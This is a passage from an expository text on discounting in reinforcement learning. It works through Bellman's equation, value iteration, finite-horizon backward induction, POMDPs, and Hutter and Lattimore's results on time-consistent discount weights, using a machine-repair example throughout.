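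Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give examples of such endings: someone switches off a robot, an engine fails, an animal dies. For durable equipment, the implied γ is very close to 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a plant with a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, whose controller acts once an hour. Twenty years contain about 175,200 hours, so γ¹⁷⁵²⁰⁰ = 0.7, and the chance of failure in any one hour is about two in a million.

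*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) argues that people often mistake a discounted problem for one with an infinite horizon, although rewards far beyond the expected ending, 1/(1 − γ) steps away, contribute almost nothing. At γ = 0.99, the expected ending is 100 steps away, and the first 69 steps carry half of the total weight.

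The equivalence fails if the agent can affect how long the process lasts. A robot on a staircase is more likely to break than a robot in a corridor, and a single γ can't represent that difference. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) points out that Shapley had already allowed the stopping probability to vary with the position and the players' actions. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a constant γ for the chance that the evaluation continues and a separate survival probability for each state and action.

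### Bellman's equation

*A Markovian decision process* (Bellman, 1957) started from the practical problem of when to replace equipment. The rest of this section uses a small version of that problem. A good machine earns 10 a day, and after each day's work it has a 20 per cent chance of becoming worn. A worn machine earns 4 a day and stays worn until it is repaired. A repair takes a day, costs 3, and leaves the machine good the next day.

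The owner has to weigh today's earnings against the machine's condition tomorrow. Bellman dealt with such choices through a recurrence, in which the best total over N stages is the best sum of an immediate reward and the expected total over the remaining N − 1. With discounting and no final date, the number of remaining stages drops out. The discounted return satisfies

Gₖ = rₖ + γGₖ₊₁,

and the best expected return from a state, V(s), is the same at every date. It must satisfy

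V(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′)],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is the Bellman equation. For the machine it becomes

V(good) = 10 + γ[0.8V(good) + 0.2V(worn)]

V(worn) = the larger of 4 + γV(worn) and −3 + γV(good).

The first line omits the repair option because repairing a good machine is never worthwhile. With γ = 0.9, the solution is V(good) ≈ 80.2 and V(worn) ≈ 69.2. The owner should repair a worn machine right away, because running it for one more day first would yield only 66.2.

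### Why the equation has exactly one solution

Since V appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, the equation might have no solution, or more than one. Discounting guarantees that it has exactly one. Let FV be the list of values obtained by putting a list V into the right-hand side, and let ‖V − W‖ be the largest difference between lists V and W in any state.

Take one state and one action. The reward R(s, a) is the same for both lists, so the two expressions in brackets differ by

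γ Σ T(s, a, s′)[V(s′) − W(s′)].

The probabilities add up to 1, so this is at most γ‖V − W‖ in size. If the brackets differ by no more than that for every action, their maxima differ by no more than that either. Hence

‖FV − FW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖.

Applying F multiplies the distance between any two lists by at most γ, which makes F a contraction with modulus γ. F leaves a solution unchanged, so the distance between two different solutions would have to be at most γ times itself, which is impossible because γ is less than 1. If one starts from any list and applies F repeatedly, each change is at most γ times the previous one, so the lists converge, and their limit is the solution.

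This method is called value iteration. For the machine, starting from zero in both states, it gives values of 10 and 4 after the first pass, and 17.9 and 7.6 after the second. After 50 passes the error is below 0.5, since 0.9⁵⁰ × 80.2 is about 0.41. If γ is 1, the proof fails, and Dewanto and Gallagher note that basic value iteration may not converge. In the machine problem, the undiscounted values keep rising by nearly 8 on each pass.

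Shapley had used the same argument for two players. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) reconstructs the proof, in which the value of a one-round game replaces the maximum and the modulus is 1 − s, where s is the smallest chance of stopping.

### A policy that can ignore the date

Once V is known, the agent can pick, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. This gives a stationary policy, one that chooses by the current state alone. (The name has nothing to do with Koopmans's stationarity.)

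No other policy does better, even one that uses the date and the whole history. By the Bellman equation, whatever action a policy takes in state s, the reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state is at most V(s). Applying this n times shows that

expected discounted reward over n steps + γⁿ × expected V after n steps ≤ V(s).

In a finite MDP the values are bounded, so the second term goes to zero as n grows, and no policy's expected return exceeds V(s). For the stationary policy each inequality is an equality, so that policy's expected return is exactly V(s).

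The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* say that stationary policies are easy to implement, and give this as a reason to study problems without a final date, especially in place of problems whose final date is distant. The owner of a machine needs only one instruction for each condition of the machine if the policy is stationary, but may need one for each condition on each day if the policy depends on the date.

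In the early 1960s, authors sometimes took for granted that the best policy is stationary, meaning that it repeats the same decision rule at every step. In *A Note on Discrete Markovian Decision Processes*, Ogawara (1964) remarked that the method then used to improve policies seemed to rest on this assumption, and that for a discount factor below 1 the assumption follows easily from theorems by the statistician David Blackwell.

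### Howard, Blackwell and the limit of no discounting

The method Ogawara had in mind came from Ronald Howard, whose book on dynamic programming and Markov processes applied it to taxicabs, baseball and car replacement. Howard (1960) computed the value of the current policy in every state, switched to any action that looked better at those values, and repeated both steps. Suppose the machine's owner starts with a policy of never repairing it. At γ = 0.9, a worn machine is then worth 40 and a good one 61.4. Repairing a worn machine would be worth −3 + 0.9 × 61.4 ≈ 52.3, so the owner switches to repairing. At the new values no other change helps, and the procedure stops.

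Howard did not treat discounting as essential. His book covers the undiscounted case first, and Dewanto and Gallagher explain that he used the average reward per step because the total may be infinite. The owner who repairs worn machines averages about 7.83 a day in the long run. But temporary gains don't affect this average, so two policies that differ only in their first thousand days have the same long-run average, even if one earns far more during those days.

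In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), Blackwell assumed a constant discount factor β below 1. He called the case β = 1 "substantially more difficult" and approached it as a limit, asking which policy is best when β is close to 1. *Infinite horizon MDPs* credits him with bringing discounting to MDPs in 1965, but his 1962 paper and Howard's book already included it.

How much does the choice of γ matter? Howard devoted part of his book to the sensitivity of the best policy to the discount factor, and the machine shows what can happen. Repairing a worn machine instead of running it gives up 7 today. Compared with a worn machine, a good one earns 6 more each day for as long as it lasts, which is worth 6/(1 − 0.8γ) if nobody ever repairs it again. A repair therefore pays when

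6γ/(1 − 0.8γ) > 7,

that is, when γ is above about 0.60. Below that the owner never repairs, and above it the owner always does. Richard Smallwood showed in 1966, as Dewanto and Gallagher report, that this pattern is general: the possible discount factors fall into a finite number of intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. In the last interval, which reaches up to 1, the optimal policy has the name Blackwell optimal, and the lecture notes *Blackwell Optimality* state the theorem that every finite MDP has a stationary policy of this kind. An owner who does not care about delay can thus use discounting as a mere device. Any γ above 0.60 leads to the same decisions, and the number chosen need not describe anyone's impatience.

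### Tractability and preference

Most of these reasons for a constant γ below 1 are about tractability. The finite total, the single equation, the contraction and the stationary policy make a problem easier to state and solve, and its answer easier to store. None of them shows that an agent should care less about later rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the finite return and the contraction as mathematical advantages of discounting.

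A lower γ also helps agents that learn from experience, because it makes their estimates of returns less noisy. If each reward carries independent noise of variance 1, the discounted return has variance 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99. But a lower γ also introduces a bias, because the agent undervalues distant rewards that its designer may care about. Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting "artificial" when the problem itself gives no reason to discount and γ is part of the solution method.

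The chance that the process will continue is a belief about the world, so it can justify discounting even for an agent with no preference about timing. This justification holds only if the chance is constant and the agent's actions don't change it. An interest rate is also a fact about the world, but it applies only to rewards that the agent can invest. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ, or about 11 per cent a step.

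The remaining reasons, impatience and time consistency, concern preference. Impatience can explain why γ is below 1, but it is equally compatible with hyperbolic discounting. Strotz had shown that time consistency singles out the exponential form only among weights that depend on delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter's earlier paper *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) mentions consistency alongside summability as part of the "analytic simplicity" of geometric discounting. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) writes that the constant rate has historically been used for practical reasons, and that he knows of no study that directly derives the MDP from axioms as a model of rationality in general. He finds this unsurprising because people had used MDPs to model particular tasks, as Bellman did with equipment.

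### Problems with a final date

The same literature always had a standard way to handle preferences that depend on the calendar. In a finite-horizon MDP the process ends at a known date H, and the agent looks for the largest total reward up to then. The rewards may carry any calendar weights dₜ. Write Vₜ(s) for the best weighted total from date t onwards. Nothing is left to earn at date H, so V_H(s) = 0 in every state, and for earlier dates

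Vₜ(s) = max over a of [dₜR(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′)Vₜ₊₁(s′)].

Backward induction solves a problem with a final date by starting there and working back one date at a time to date 0. Each step uses values that the previous step has already produced, so the method needs no contraction and no γ below 1. It does need one value function for every date.

Suppose a contractor leases the machine for five days, dates 0 to 4, and counts each day's earnings equally.

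| Date | Value of a good machine | Worn: run it today | Worn: repair it today | Best action if worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | run |
| 3 | 18.8 | 8.0 | 7.0 | run |
| 2 | 26.6 | 12.0 | 15.8 | repair |
| 1 | 34.5 | 19.8 | 23.6 | repair |
| 0 | 42.3 | 27.6 | 31.5 | repair |

A repair always reduces that day's reward by 7. A repair on date 3 leaves one day with a good machine, which is worth 6 more than a day with a worn one. A repair on date 2 leaves two days, and the advantage is 10.8. So the contractor repairs a worn machine through date 2 and runs it as it is from date 3. Dewanto and Gallagher give a similar example from basketball, where a shot from beyond the halfway line is the best choice only in the last seconds.

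The contractor keeps to this plan, as any agent with calendar weights would. If the lease had no fixed end and the owner took the machine back with probability 0.1 after each day, the contractor would face the discounted problem with γ = 0.9 and would repair the machine whenever it was worn.

Backward induction works for more than weighted sums of rewards. Bellman's principle of optimality says that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the state it has reached. Furukawa and Iwamoto trace this principle to two properties of the total. The total must be recursive, so that one can compute it from today's reward and the total from tomorrow onward, and monotone, so that a better total from tomorrow onward never makes today's total worse. For example, if an investor's wealth grows by some factor each year, the product of those factors has both properties.

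### Adding a clock to the state

Replacing each state s with the pair (t, s) turns a date-dependent problem into an ordinary MDP. An action a moves the process from (t, s) to (t + 1, s′) with the original probability T(s, a, s′). The reward in (t, s) is dₜRₜ(s, a), where Rₜ may also vary with the date. After date H, the process enters a final state where the reward is always zero.

A policy that depends only on the pair (t, s) is stationary in this MDP and date-dependent in the original problem. The contractor's rule becomes "repair in (0, worn), (1, worn) and (2, worn); run in every other state".

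Without a final date the clock never stops, and there are infinitely many pairs. It then helps to measure value in units of the current date's weight. With positive weights, write Wₜ(s) for the best return from date t divided by dₜ, so that

Wₜ(s) = max over a of [Rₜ(s, a) + (dₜ₊₁/dₜ) Σ T(s, a, s′)Wₜ₊₁(s′)].

The ratio dₜ₊₁/dₜ replaces γ. If every ratio is at most some β < 1 and the rewards are bounded, the contraction proof still works, with modulus β. The ratios can differ. For example, if an agent multiplies the weight by 0.8 after each weekday and by 0.95 after each weekend day, the modulus is 0.95.

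For the weights 1/(t + 1)², the ratio of each weight to the one before it starts at 0.25 and climbs towards 1, so no single discount factor β can produce them. Their sum is still finite, at about 1.64. If no reward exceeds B in size, ignoring all rewards from date N onwards changes the value of any policy by less than B/N, so one can choose a large N and work backwards from there.

Adding the date to the state multiplies the number of states. A problem with 10,000 states and 1,000 dates becomes one with 10 million pairs, and without further structure the agent has to store a value and an action for each. Sometimes the agent doesn't need the full date. The agent with weekday and weekend factors needs only the day of the week, because its ratios repeat every week. In a replacement problem where new machines get better every year, the state has to contain both the age of the machine and the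 year, but 20 ages and 30 years make only 600 pairs.

Computing time can also grow more slowly than the number of dates. *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* shows that if transitions and rewards are the same at every date, one can find a nearly optimal solution for H dates in time proportional to the logarithm of H. Making the horizon ten times as long then adds only a fixed amount of work. If the rewards change irregularly from date to date, there is no such shortcut in general.

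Dependence on the date also makes learning harder. An agent can visit the pair (t, s) at most once per attempt in a task of fixed length, and at most once ever in a single endless life. If it learns a separate value for each pair, it can't apply what it learns about a worn machine on date 1 to date 2. It can avoid much of this waste when only the weights depend on the date. The machine wears out in the same way on every date, so the agent can pool its experience to estimate T and R, then compute the values for each date by backward induction.

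### Partial observation

In a POMDP, the agent chooses by its belief state b, where b(s) is the probability of state s. Under exponential discounting with constant rewards, b can play the part of the state in the Bellman equation:

V(b) = max over a of [Σ b(s)R(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a)V(b′)].

The second sum runs over the possible observations o, and b′ is the agent's belief after taking action a and seeing o. The contraction proof still holds even though there are infinitely many beliefs, because it used only the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. The agent again has one value function for all dates and a best policy that depends only on its belief.

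Suppose nobody can see whether the machine is worn, and the earnings remain unknown until the end. The contractor's belief is then a single number b, the probability that the machine is worn. It is 0 after a repair and rises with each day of use, to 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 and so on. At γ = 0.9 and without a deadline, the best rule is to run the machine for six days, repair it on the seventh, and start again, whatever the date.

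When there is a deadline and every day's earnings count equally, the contractor's best action depends on the date as well as the belief. After five days of use, the machine is worn with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. Given that belief and four days left, repairing the machine earns an expected 23.6 and running it earns 21.8, so repair is better. With three days left, repairing it earns 15.8 and running it earns 16.8, so running it is better. The contractor therefore has to keep track of the pair (t, b), with a separate value function Vₜ(b) for each date.

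Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik solved the finite-horizon problem in 1973. Each plan for the remaining steps has an expected reward that is linear in the belief, because it is an average over the possible states. Vₜ is the maximum of these linear functions, so it consists of finitely many linear pieces. With three days left, for example, the contractor's value is the larger of 26.64 − 14.64b, for running the machine, and 15.8, for repairing it. The two lines cross at a belief of about 0.74, and repairing is better above that belief. With two actions and two observations, the number of possible plans grows from 2 for one step to 8 for two, 128 for three and 32,768 for four, although many of them are never the best at any belief.

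In 1978, Sondik extended the work to discounted problems with no final date. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's 1998 paper brought POMDPs to a wide audience in AI. It gave an algorithm that computes the value functions for one step, two steps and so on, discarding plans that are never the best, until further steps change little. The algorithm therefore solves a series of finite-horizon problems even when γ is constant. Discounting guarantees that the value functions converge, and lets the agent keep only the last one instead of one for every date.

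## 2002 to 2014: calendar weights in the theory of general agents

With a constant discount factor, an agent in an MDP or POMDP can use one value function for all dates and a policy that ignores the date. Both benefits require a state or belief state that can recur. In 2002, Hutter studied agents without that assumption in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. The next observation and reward may depend on everything the agent has seen and done, so the agent must base its choices on its whole history. That history grows with every step and never repeats, so the policy has to cover every date separately even if the discount factor is constant. Weights that vary with the date therefore make the policy no more complicated.

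The agent also doesn't know which environment it is in. Hutter gives it a list of possible environments, each with a prior probability, and it maximises the expected reward averaged over the list. The most general version is a theoretical agent called AIXI, whose list contains every environment that a computer program can describe. Those with shorter programs get higher prior probabilities. Hutter asked whether such an agent eventually does as well as one that knew the true environment from the start. The answer depends on how far ahead the agent looks, which is a strong reason to consider weights other than γᵗ.

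### Three ways to value an endless future

A small problem from Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, shows what can go wrong when an agent has no known final date. On each date the agent can wait or collect. If it first collects on date k, it receives (k − 1)/k, and it never receives anything else. The reward is therefore 0 on date 1, 1/2 on date 2, 2/3 on date 3, and so on towards 1. (Dates in this section start at 1, as they do in Hutter's work.)

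An agent that maximises its total reward over a lifespan of m dates collects its reward on the last date. But often nobody knows the lifespan in advance, for example because people keep a system running only as long as it performs well. Taking the limit of an infinite lifespan doesn't help, because the best date to collect goes to infinity as m grows, so an agent that follows the limiting policy waits for ever and gets nothing.

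Another option is a window that moves with the agent, such as one that covers only the current date and the next. On date k, Hutter's agent can collect (k − 1)/k now or k/(k + 1) tomorrow. Tomorrow's reward is larger, so it plans to wait. The next day it faces the same choice with slightly larger rewards and waits again, so it too gets nothing.

Exponential discounting solves this problem. At γ = 0.9, collecting on date 4 is worth 0.9⁴ × 3/4 ≈ 0.492, compared with 0.486 on date 3 and 0.472 on date 5. The agent plans to collect on date 4 and does so. Hutter objects that a constant γ fixes how far ahead the agent looks, and that whatever the distance, some task requires looking further. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Raising γ as the agent gets older would make its plans inconsistent again.

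### Weights fixed to dates, or no weights at all

Hutter instead attaches a weight dₜ to each date t and leaves it there. The weights can follow any pattern as long as their sum is finite. Write Γₖ = dₖ + dₖ₊₁ + … for the weight still ahead at date k. The value of a future at that date is

Vₖ = (dₖrₖ + dₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + …) / Γₖ.

Dividing by Γₖ turns the sum into a weighted average, so if every reward lies between 0 and 1, Vₖ does too, however small the remaining weights have become. The division doesn't change the agent's choices. If dₜ = γᵗ, Vₖ is 1 − γ times the usual discounted return. If dₜ is 1 up to date m and 0 afterwards, Vₖ is the average reward over the rest of the agent's lifespan.

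In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed using no discount weights. As Lattimore and Hutter explain the idea, an environment's rewards can already reflect a preference for early or late rewards, as well as the risk of waiting. The agent adds up its rewards, and the theory covers only environments whose total reward is bounded. This excludes a job that pays 1 a day forever, but allows one that pays 0.9 on day 1, 0.81 on day 2 and so on, for a total of 9. If all other rewards shrink at the same rate, the undiscounted agent acts like an exponential discounter.

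Lattimore and Hutter call this approach elegant because it allows far more complex preferences about time than a list of weights does. For example, the rewards from one activity can shrink faster than those from another. But discount weights let whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is. Without them, someone still has to decide how fast the rewards shrink and build that decision into every environment.

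### The characterisation theorem

Hutter's agent keeps one list of weights for life, so its utility is fixed and it can't come into conflict with itself. Lattimore and Hutter allowed the agent to use a new list dᵏ at every decision date k. They asked which collections of lists are time-consistent in their strict sense, meaning that any two lists in a collection yield the same optimal policies in every environment.

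They proved that the agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every decision date k, there is a number αₖ > 0 such that

dᵏₜ = αₖd¹ₜ for every date t ≥ k.

In other words, each later list of weights must be a positive multiple of the first list over the dates that remain. Suppose the weights at date 1 are 6, 3 and 2 for dates 1, 2 and 3. At date 2, weights of 9 and 6 for dates 2 and 3 satisfy the condition, because each is three times the original weight. Weights of 9 and 5 violate it, because 9 is three times the original weight but 5 is only two and a half times.

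The condition is sufficient because, as with exponential weights, multiplying all the remaining weights by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that the condition is necessary by constructing, for any collection of lists that violates it, an environment where two of the lists lead to different choices. In this environment, the agent chooses at date k between a reward of r at date t₁ and a reward of 1 at a later date t₂. All other rewards are zero.

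The first step is to show that both lists must have zero weight at the same dates. Suppose date t has a positive weight in the first list but zero weight in list k. With r = 0 and t₂ = t, the choice is between nothing and a reward of 1 at date t. Both options are worth zero under list k, so both are optimal, but only the reward is optimal under the first list. The sets of optimal policies differ, so the agent is not time-consistent. The same argument works with the two lists swapped.

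The second step compares ratios of weights, as in the proof of Strotz's result, but for any two dates with positive weights. Under any list d, the agent prefers the later reward exactly when

dₜ₂ / dₜ₁ > r.

If list k isn't a multiple of the first list, there are two remaining dates whose weights have a different ratio in each list. If r is halfway between the two ratios, the agent prefers the later reward under one list and the earlier reward under the other. A consistent agent must therefore have the same ratios in both lists, so dᵏₜ/d¹ₜ is the same number, αₖ, for all remaining dates with positive weight.

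In the example with weights of 9 and 5, the ratio of date 3 to date 2 is 2/3 in the first list and 5/9 in the second, so r is about 0.61. At date 1 the agent values the reward of 0.61 at date 2 at 1.83 and the reward of 1 at date 3 at 2, and plans to wait. At date 2 it values them at 5.5 and 5, and takes the smaller reward. (Lattimore and Hutter keep rewards between 0 and 1. If r comes out above 1, one can divide both rewards by r.)

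*Time Consistent Discounting* gives an earlier proof, in which the two rewards are set so that the agent is indifferent between them under the first list. A consistent agent must then also be indifferent under list k, which is possible only if the ratio of the two rewards' weights is the same in both lists.

The two-option environment is deterministic and fully visible to the agent, so limiting the theory to such environments would not make any more weights consistent. If weights depend only on delay, the theorem leaves only the exponential form, in agreement with Strotz. It also shows that one can construct every other consistent agent by choosing any list of weights for date 1 and keeping it at every later date, apart from changes of scale.

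The theorem presupposes that an optimal policy exists. To guarantee this, Lattimore and Hutter assume that the expected weighted reward from date t onwards goes to zero as t grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the agent's policy. This always holds when rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite sum. For an undiscounted agent, the assumption excludes some environments, including Hutter's waiting problem, where no policy is best because the agent can always do a little better by waiting one more day.

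### Which familiar weights are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter review several common kinds of weights. By the theorem, weights are consistent exactly when, for each t, the ratio of the weight of date t + 1 to the weight of date t is the same at every decision date k. The table also shows what an agent with each kind of weights does in the waiting problem.

| Weights at decision date k | Weight of date t + 1 relative to date t | Consistent? | Waiting problem |
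|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric: 0.9ᵗ | 0.9 | yes | collects 3/4 on date 4 |
| Fixed lifetime: 1 up to date 10, then 0 | 1 up to t = 9, then 0 | yes | collects 9/10 on date 10 |
| Power: 1/t² | t²/(t + 1)² | yes | collects 1/2 on date 2 |
| Moving window: 1 on dates k and k + 1, then 0 | 1 if t = k, 0 if t = k + 1 | no | never collects |
| Hyperbolic: 1/(1 + 0.2(t − k)) | depends on t − k | no | collects 2/3 on date 3 |

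In the waiting problem, the hyperbolic agent plans on date 1 to collect on date 3, and it does. But the same weights made an agent drop its plan when it could have 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31. The theorem rules these weights out because they lead to a conflict in some environment, even if the agent never encounters it. Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead and so use a moving window. Lattimore and Hutter remark that such programs seldom seem to be seriously inconsistent, presumably because most games don't reward endless postponement as the waiting problem does.

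Fixed-lifetime weights are consistent, but they require the designer to know the agent's lifespan in advance. They also make it meaningless to ask how well the agent does in the long run. Power weights avoid both problems. They have the form t^(−β), with β above 1 so that their sum is finite.

### How far ahead the agent looks

To compare weights, Hutter defines the effective horizon at date k as the smallest number of steps h after which at most half of the remaining weight is left:

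Γₖ₊ₕ ≤ ½Γₖ.

For geometric weights, Γₖ = γᵏ/(1 − γ), so Γₖ₊ₕ is γʰ times Γₖ. The date k cancels, and the horizon is

h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ).

This gives the 69 steps mentioned in the previous section when γ = 0.99, and about 14 steps when γ = 0.95, whatever the date.

The horizon grows over time for power weights. The calculation is easiest with the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), which are almost equal to 1/t² at later dates. Each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so in the sum from date k onwards everything cancels except 1/k, which gives Γₖ = 1/k. Half of this remains when 1/(k + h) = 1/(2k), so h = k. The weights 1/t² also give a horizon of about k steps at date k.

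| Weights | Horizon at date 10 | At date 100 | At date 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99ᵗ | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 1 up to date 1,000, then 0 | 496 | 451 | 1 |
| 1/t² | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1/t^1.5 | about 30 | about 300 | about 3,000 |

With weights 1/(t ln² t), the horizon grows even faster, to roughly k² steps at date k. Hyperbolic delay weights have no half-weight mark because their sum is infinite. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite but leaves the weights time-inconsistent.

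An agent that gives date t a weight of 1/t² becomes more patient over time without revising its plans. On date 1, it values tomorrow a quarter as much as today, and on date 100 it values tomorrow 98 per cent as much as today. Its plans don't change because on date 1 it already weighted date 101 at 98 per cent of date 100. A hyperbolic agent's weights depend on the delay from the present, so it would discount date 101 relative to date 100 much more on date 100 than it did on date 1.

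Hutter favours power weights because the designer does not have to choose a time scale, whether a lifespan m or a typical distance 1/(1 − γ). He adds, as a casual observation, that people aged k years perhaps do not usually plan more than about k years ahead. But power weights require a starting date. If an engineer resets the agent's clock to 1, the agent becomes short-sighted again, even if it keeps everything it has learnt.

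### Why a growing horizon helps exploration

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to give up some reward to learn about it. The simplest model of this trade-off is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among machines whose payouts it doesn't know. Hutter notes that for every γ below 1, the policy with the highest expected discounted reward can settle on an inferior machine for good, because the benefit of further exploration lies too far in the future to outweigh the reward given up to get it.

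Suppose one machine always gives a reward of 0.5. A second machine gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it gives 1. Trying the second machine once would reveal which reward it gives. This would lower today's expected reward by 0.499, and with probability 0.001 it would let the agent get an extra 0.5 on every later date.

At γ = 0.99, all later dates together weigh 99 times as much as today. The expected benefit of trying the second machine once is 0.001 × 0.5 × 99 ≈ 0.05, far less than the expected loss. The comparison is the same on every date, so the agent never tries the machine. If the machine is good, the agent loses 0.5 per step forever.

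With weights 1/(t(t + 1)), all the dates after date k together weigh k times as much as date k itself. Trying the second machine is better than never trying it once 0.001 × 0.5 × k exceeds 0.499, which first happens at date 999. Because the agent grows more patient, it does even better by delaying the try until around date 2,000, which is the best time for it. The agent can make this plan on date 1 and then carry it out. If the second machine is good, the loss stops once the agent tries it, and that loss shrinks towards zero as a share of the agent's whole life.

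In his 2002 paper, Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing if its average value converges to the best achievable value in every environment the agent considers possible. He proved that if some policy is self-optimizing, then so is the policy that maximises expected reward under the agent's prior probabilities. For ergodic MDPs, which are roughly those where no mistake is permanent, self-optimizing policies exist if the effective horizon tends to infinity, as it does with power weights but not with geometric weights.

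But a longer horizon doesn't always help. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) considers all deterministic environments that a computer can simulate. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, the gap between its value and the best possible value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. The paper shows that no such policy exists with weights 1/(t(t + 1)), but that one does with geometric weights, although no computer could carry it out.

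This reverses the result for ergodic MDPs, and the length of the horizon explains why. An environment may contain a large reward that appears only after the agent has taken an apparently worse action many times in a row. To rule out such rewards within its horizon, an agent at date k with weights 1/(t(t + 1)) would have to keep taking the worse action until about date 2k. Doing this repeatedly takes up a substantial share of the agent's life, but if it stops, it may never find the reward. An agent with geometric weights needs to test only stretches of bounded length, and it can space them increasingly far apart. It also has an easier standard to meet, because rewards far beyond its horizon hardly affect its value.

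Maximising expected reward under fixed prior probabilities does not produce the policy that succeeds with geometric weights, so Lattimore and Hutter had to add a separate rule that makes the agent explore. They cite Laurent Orseau's proof that no agent relying on its prior probabilities alone is weakly asymptotically optimal when the list covers all computable environments, including random ones. The reason is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

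### Discounted value and average reward

One could also judge an agent by its long-run average reward, which requires no choice of weights. In a 2006 paper, Hutter compared this average with the discounted value Vₖ of the future from date k onwards, as k grows. He found that if both converge, their limits are equal. The result holds for every bounded sequence of rewards and for all weights that have a finite sum and never increase.

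The last condition is necessary. Suppose rewards alternate between 1 and 0, and the weights are zero on exactly the dates when the reward is 1. Then the discounted value is always 0, although the average reward is 1/2.

Either limit can fail to exist. If the rewards are one 1, then two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, and so on, the average reward tends to 1/2. But under geometric weights the discounted value keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become much longer than the agent's fixed horizon. With weights 1/(t(t + 1)), the horizon grows faster than the runs do, and the discounted value tends to 1/2.

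The opposite can happen if each run is twice as long as the one before. The average reward then swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, because each new run makes up a large share of the past. But with weights 1/(t ln² t), whose horizon grows like k², the discounted value tends to 1/2.

Hutter showed that the growth of the horizon decides which limit guarantees the other. His theorems measure it by the ratio Γₖ/dₖ, the remaining weight in units of today's weight:

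- If Γₖ/dₖ grows at least in proportion to k, then whenever the average reward has a limit, the discounted value has one too.
- If Γₖ/dₖ grows at most in proportion to k, then whenever the discounted value has a limit, the average reward has one too.

The ratio is constant at 1/(1 − γ) for geometric weights, so only the second statement applies. It grows faster than k for weights 1/(t ln² t), so only the first statement applies. Power weights satisfy the conditions of both statements, so either limit exists exactly when the other does.

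These theorems compare two ways of valuing the same sequence of rewards, but an agent that maximises one value can act differently from an agent that maximises the other. In the waiting problem, the long-run average is zero whatever the agent does, because it receives at most one reward. An agent that maximises only this average therefore has no reason ever to collect, while an agent with weights 1/t² collects a reward of 1/2 on date 2.

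## 2011 to 2019: how an agent acts when its discount weights conflict

By Lattimore and Hutter's characterisation theorem, an agent whose lists of discount weights are not multiples of one another will want to abandon its plan in at least one environment. Its behaviour there depends on whether it foresees the change and whether it can bind itself to the original plan.

A naive agent does not foresee that its weights will change. At each date it makes the plan that is best by its current weights and takes the first step of that plan. A precommitted agent makes the same plan at the start but binds itself to carry it out. A sophisticated agent can't bind itself, but it predicts what it will choose later and takes the action that is best given those later choices.

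All three approaches go back to Strotz. His spendthrift is naive, and he called the other two the "strategy of precommitment" and the "strategy of consistent planning". According to *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2007), the words "naive" and "sophisticated" apparently come from a 1968 paper by Robert Pollak.

An example from Lattimore and Hutter distinguishes the three. At date 1, the agent can take a reward of 4 and get nothing more, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, at date 2 it can take 3 and finish, or take 1 and receive another 3 at date 3. At date 1, the agent gives rewards at dates 1, 2 and 3 weights of 2, 1 and 2. At date 2, it gives rewards at dates 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1.

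| Agent | Rewards it receives | Value by the weights of date 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1, then 3 | 5 |
| Precommitted | 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 |
| Sophisticated | 4 | 8 |

The naive agent continues because it expects to get the 9. But at date 2 the immediate 3 is worth 9 to it and the other option is worth only 6, so it takes the 3. The sophisticated agent predicts at date 1 that it would do the same, so continuing is worth only 5 to it, and it takes the 4.

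Strotz gave everyday examples of precommitment, such as Christmas savings clubs and his own choice to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine. He thought people would bind themselves more often if they knew their future wants and opportunities. Because they don't know these, they also pay to keep their options open.

### Correcting Strotz's consistent planner

Strotz believed that a consistent planner should replace her true weights with exponential ones that initially fall at the same rate. Tyson reports that Pollak soon found this analysis defective. The rule can go wrong for the person who has 100 units of food for three days and weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. It would give her weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so she would eat 57.1 units on day 0.

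But she knows that on day 1 she will divide whatever is left in the ratio 2 to 1. Her satisfaction is logarithmic, so this ratio doesn't affect how much she should save. By her true weights, today counts 1 and the other two days together count 5/6, so she should eat 100/(1 + 5/6) ≈ 54.5 units. The naive person eats exactly the same amount. In this problem foresight spares her the surprise on day 1 but does not change a single meal. (Strotz worked in continuous time, and conceded that a version with one choice per period would be more complex.)

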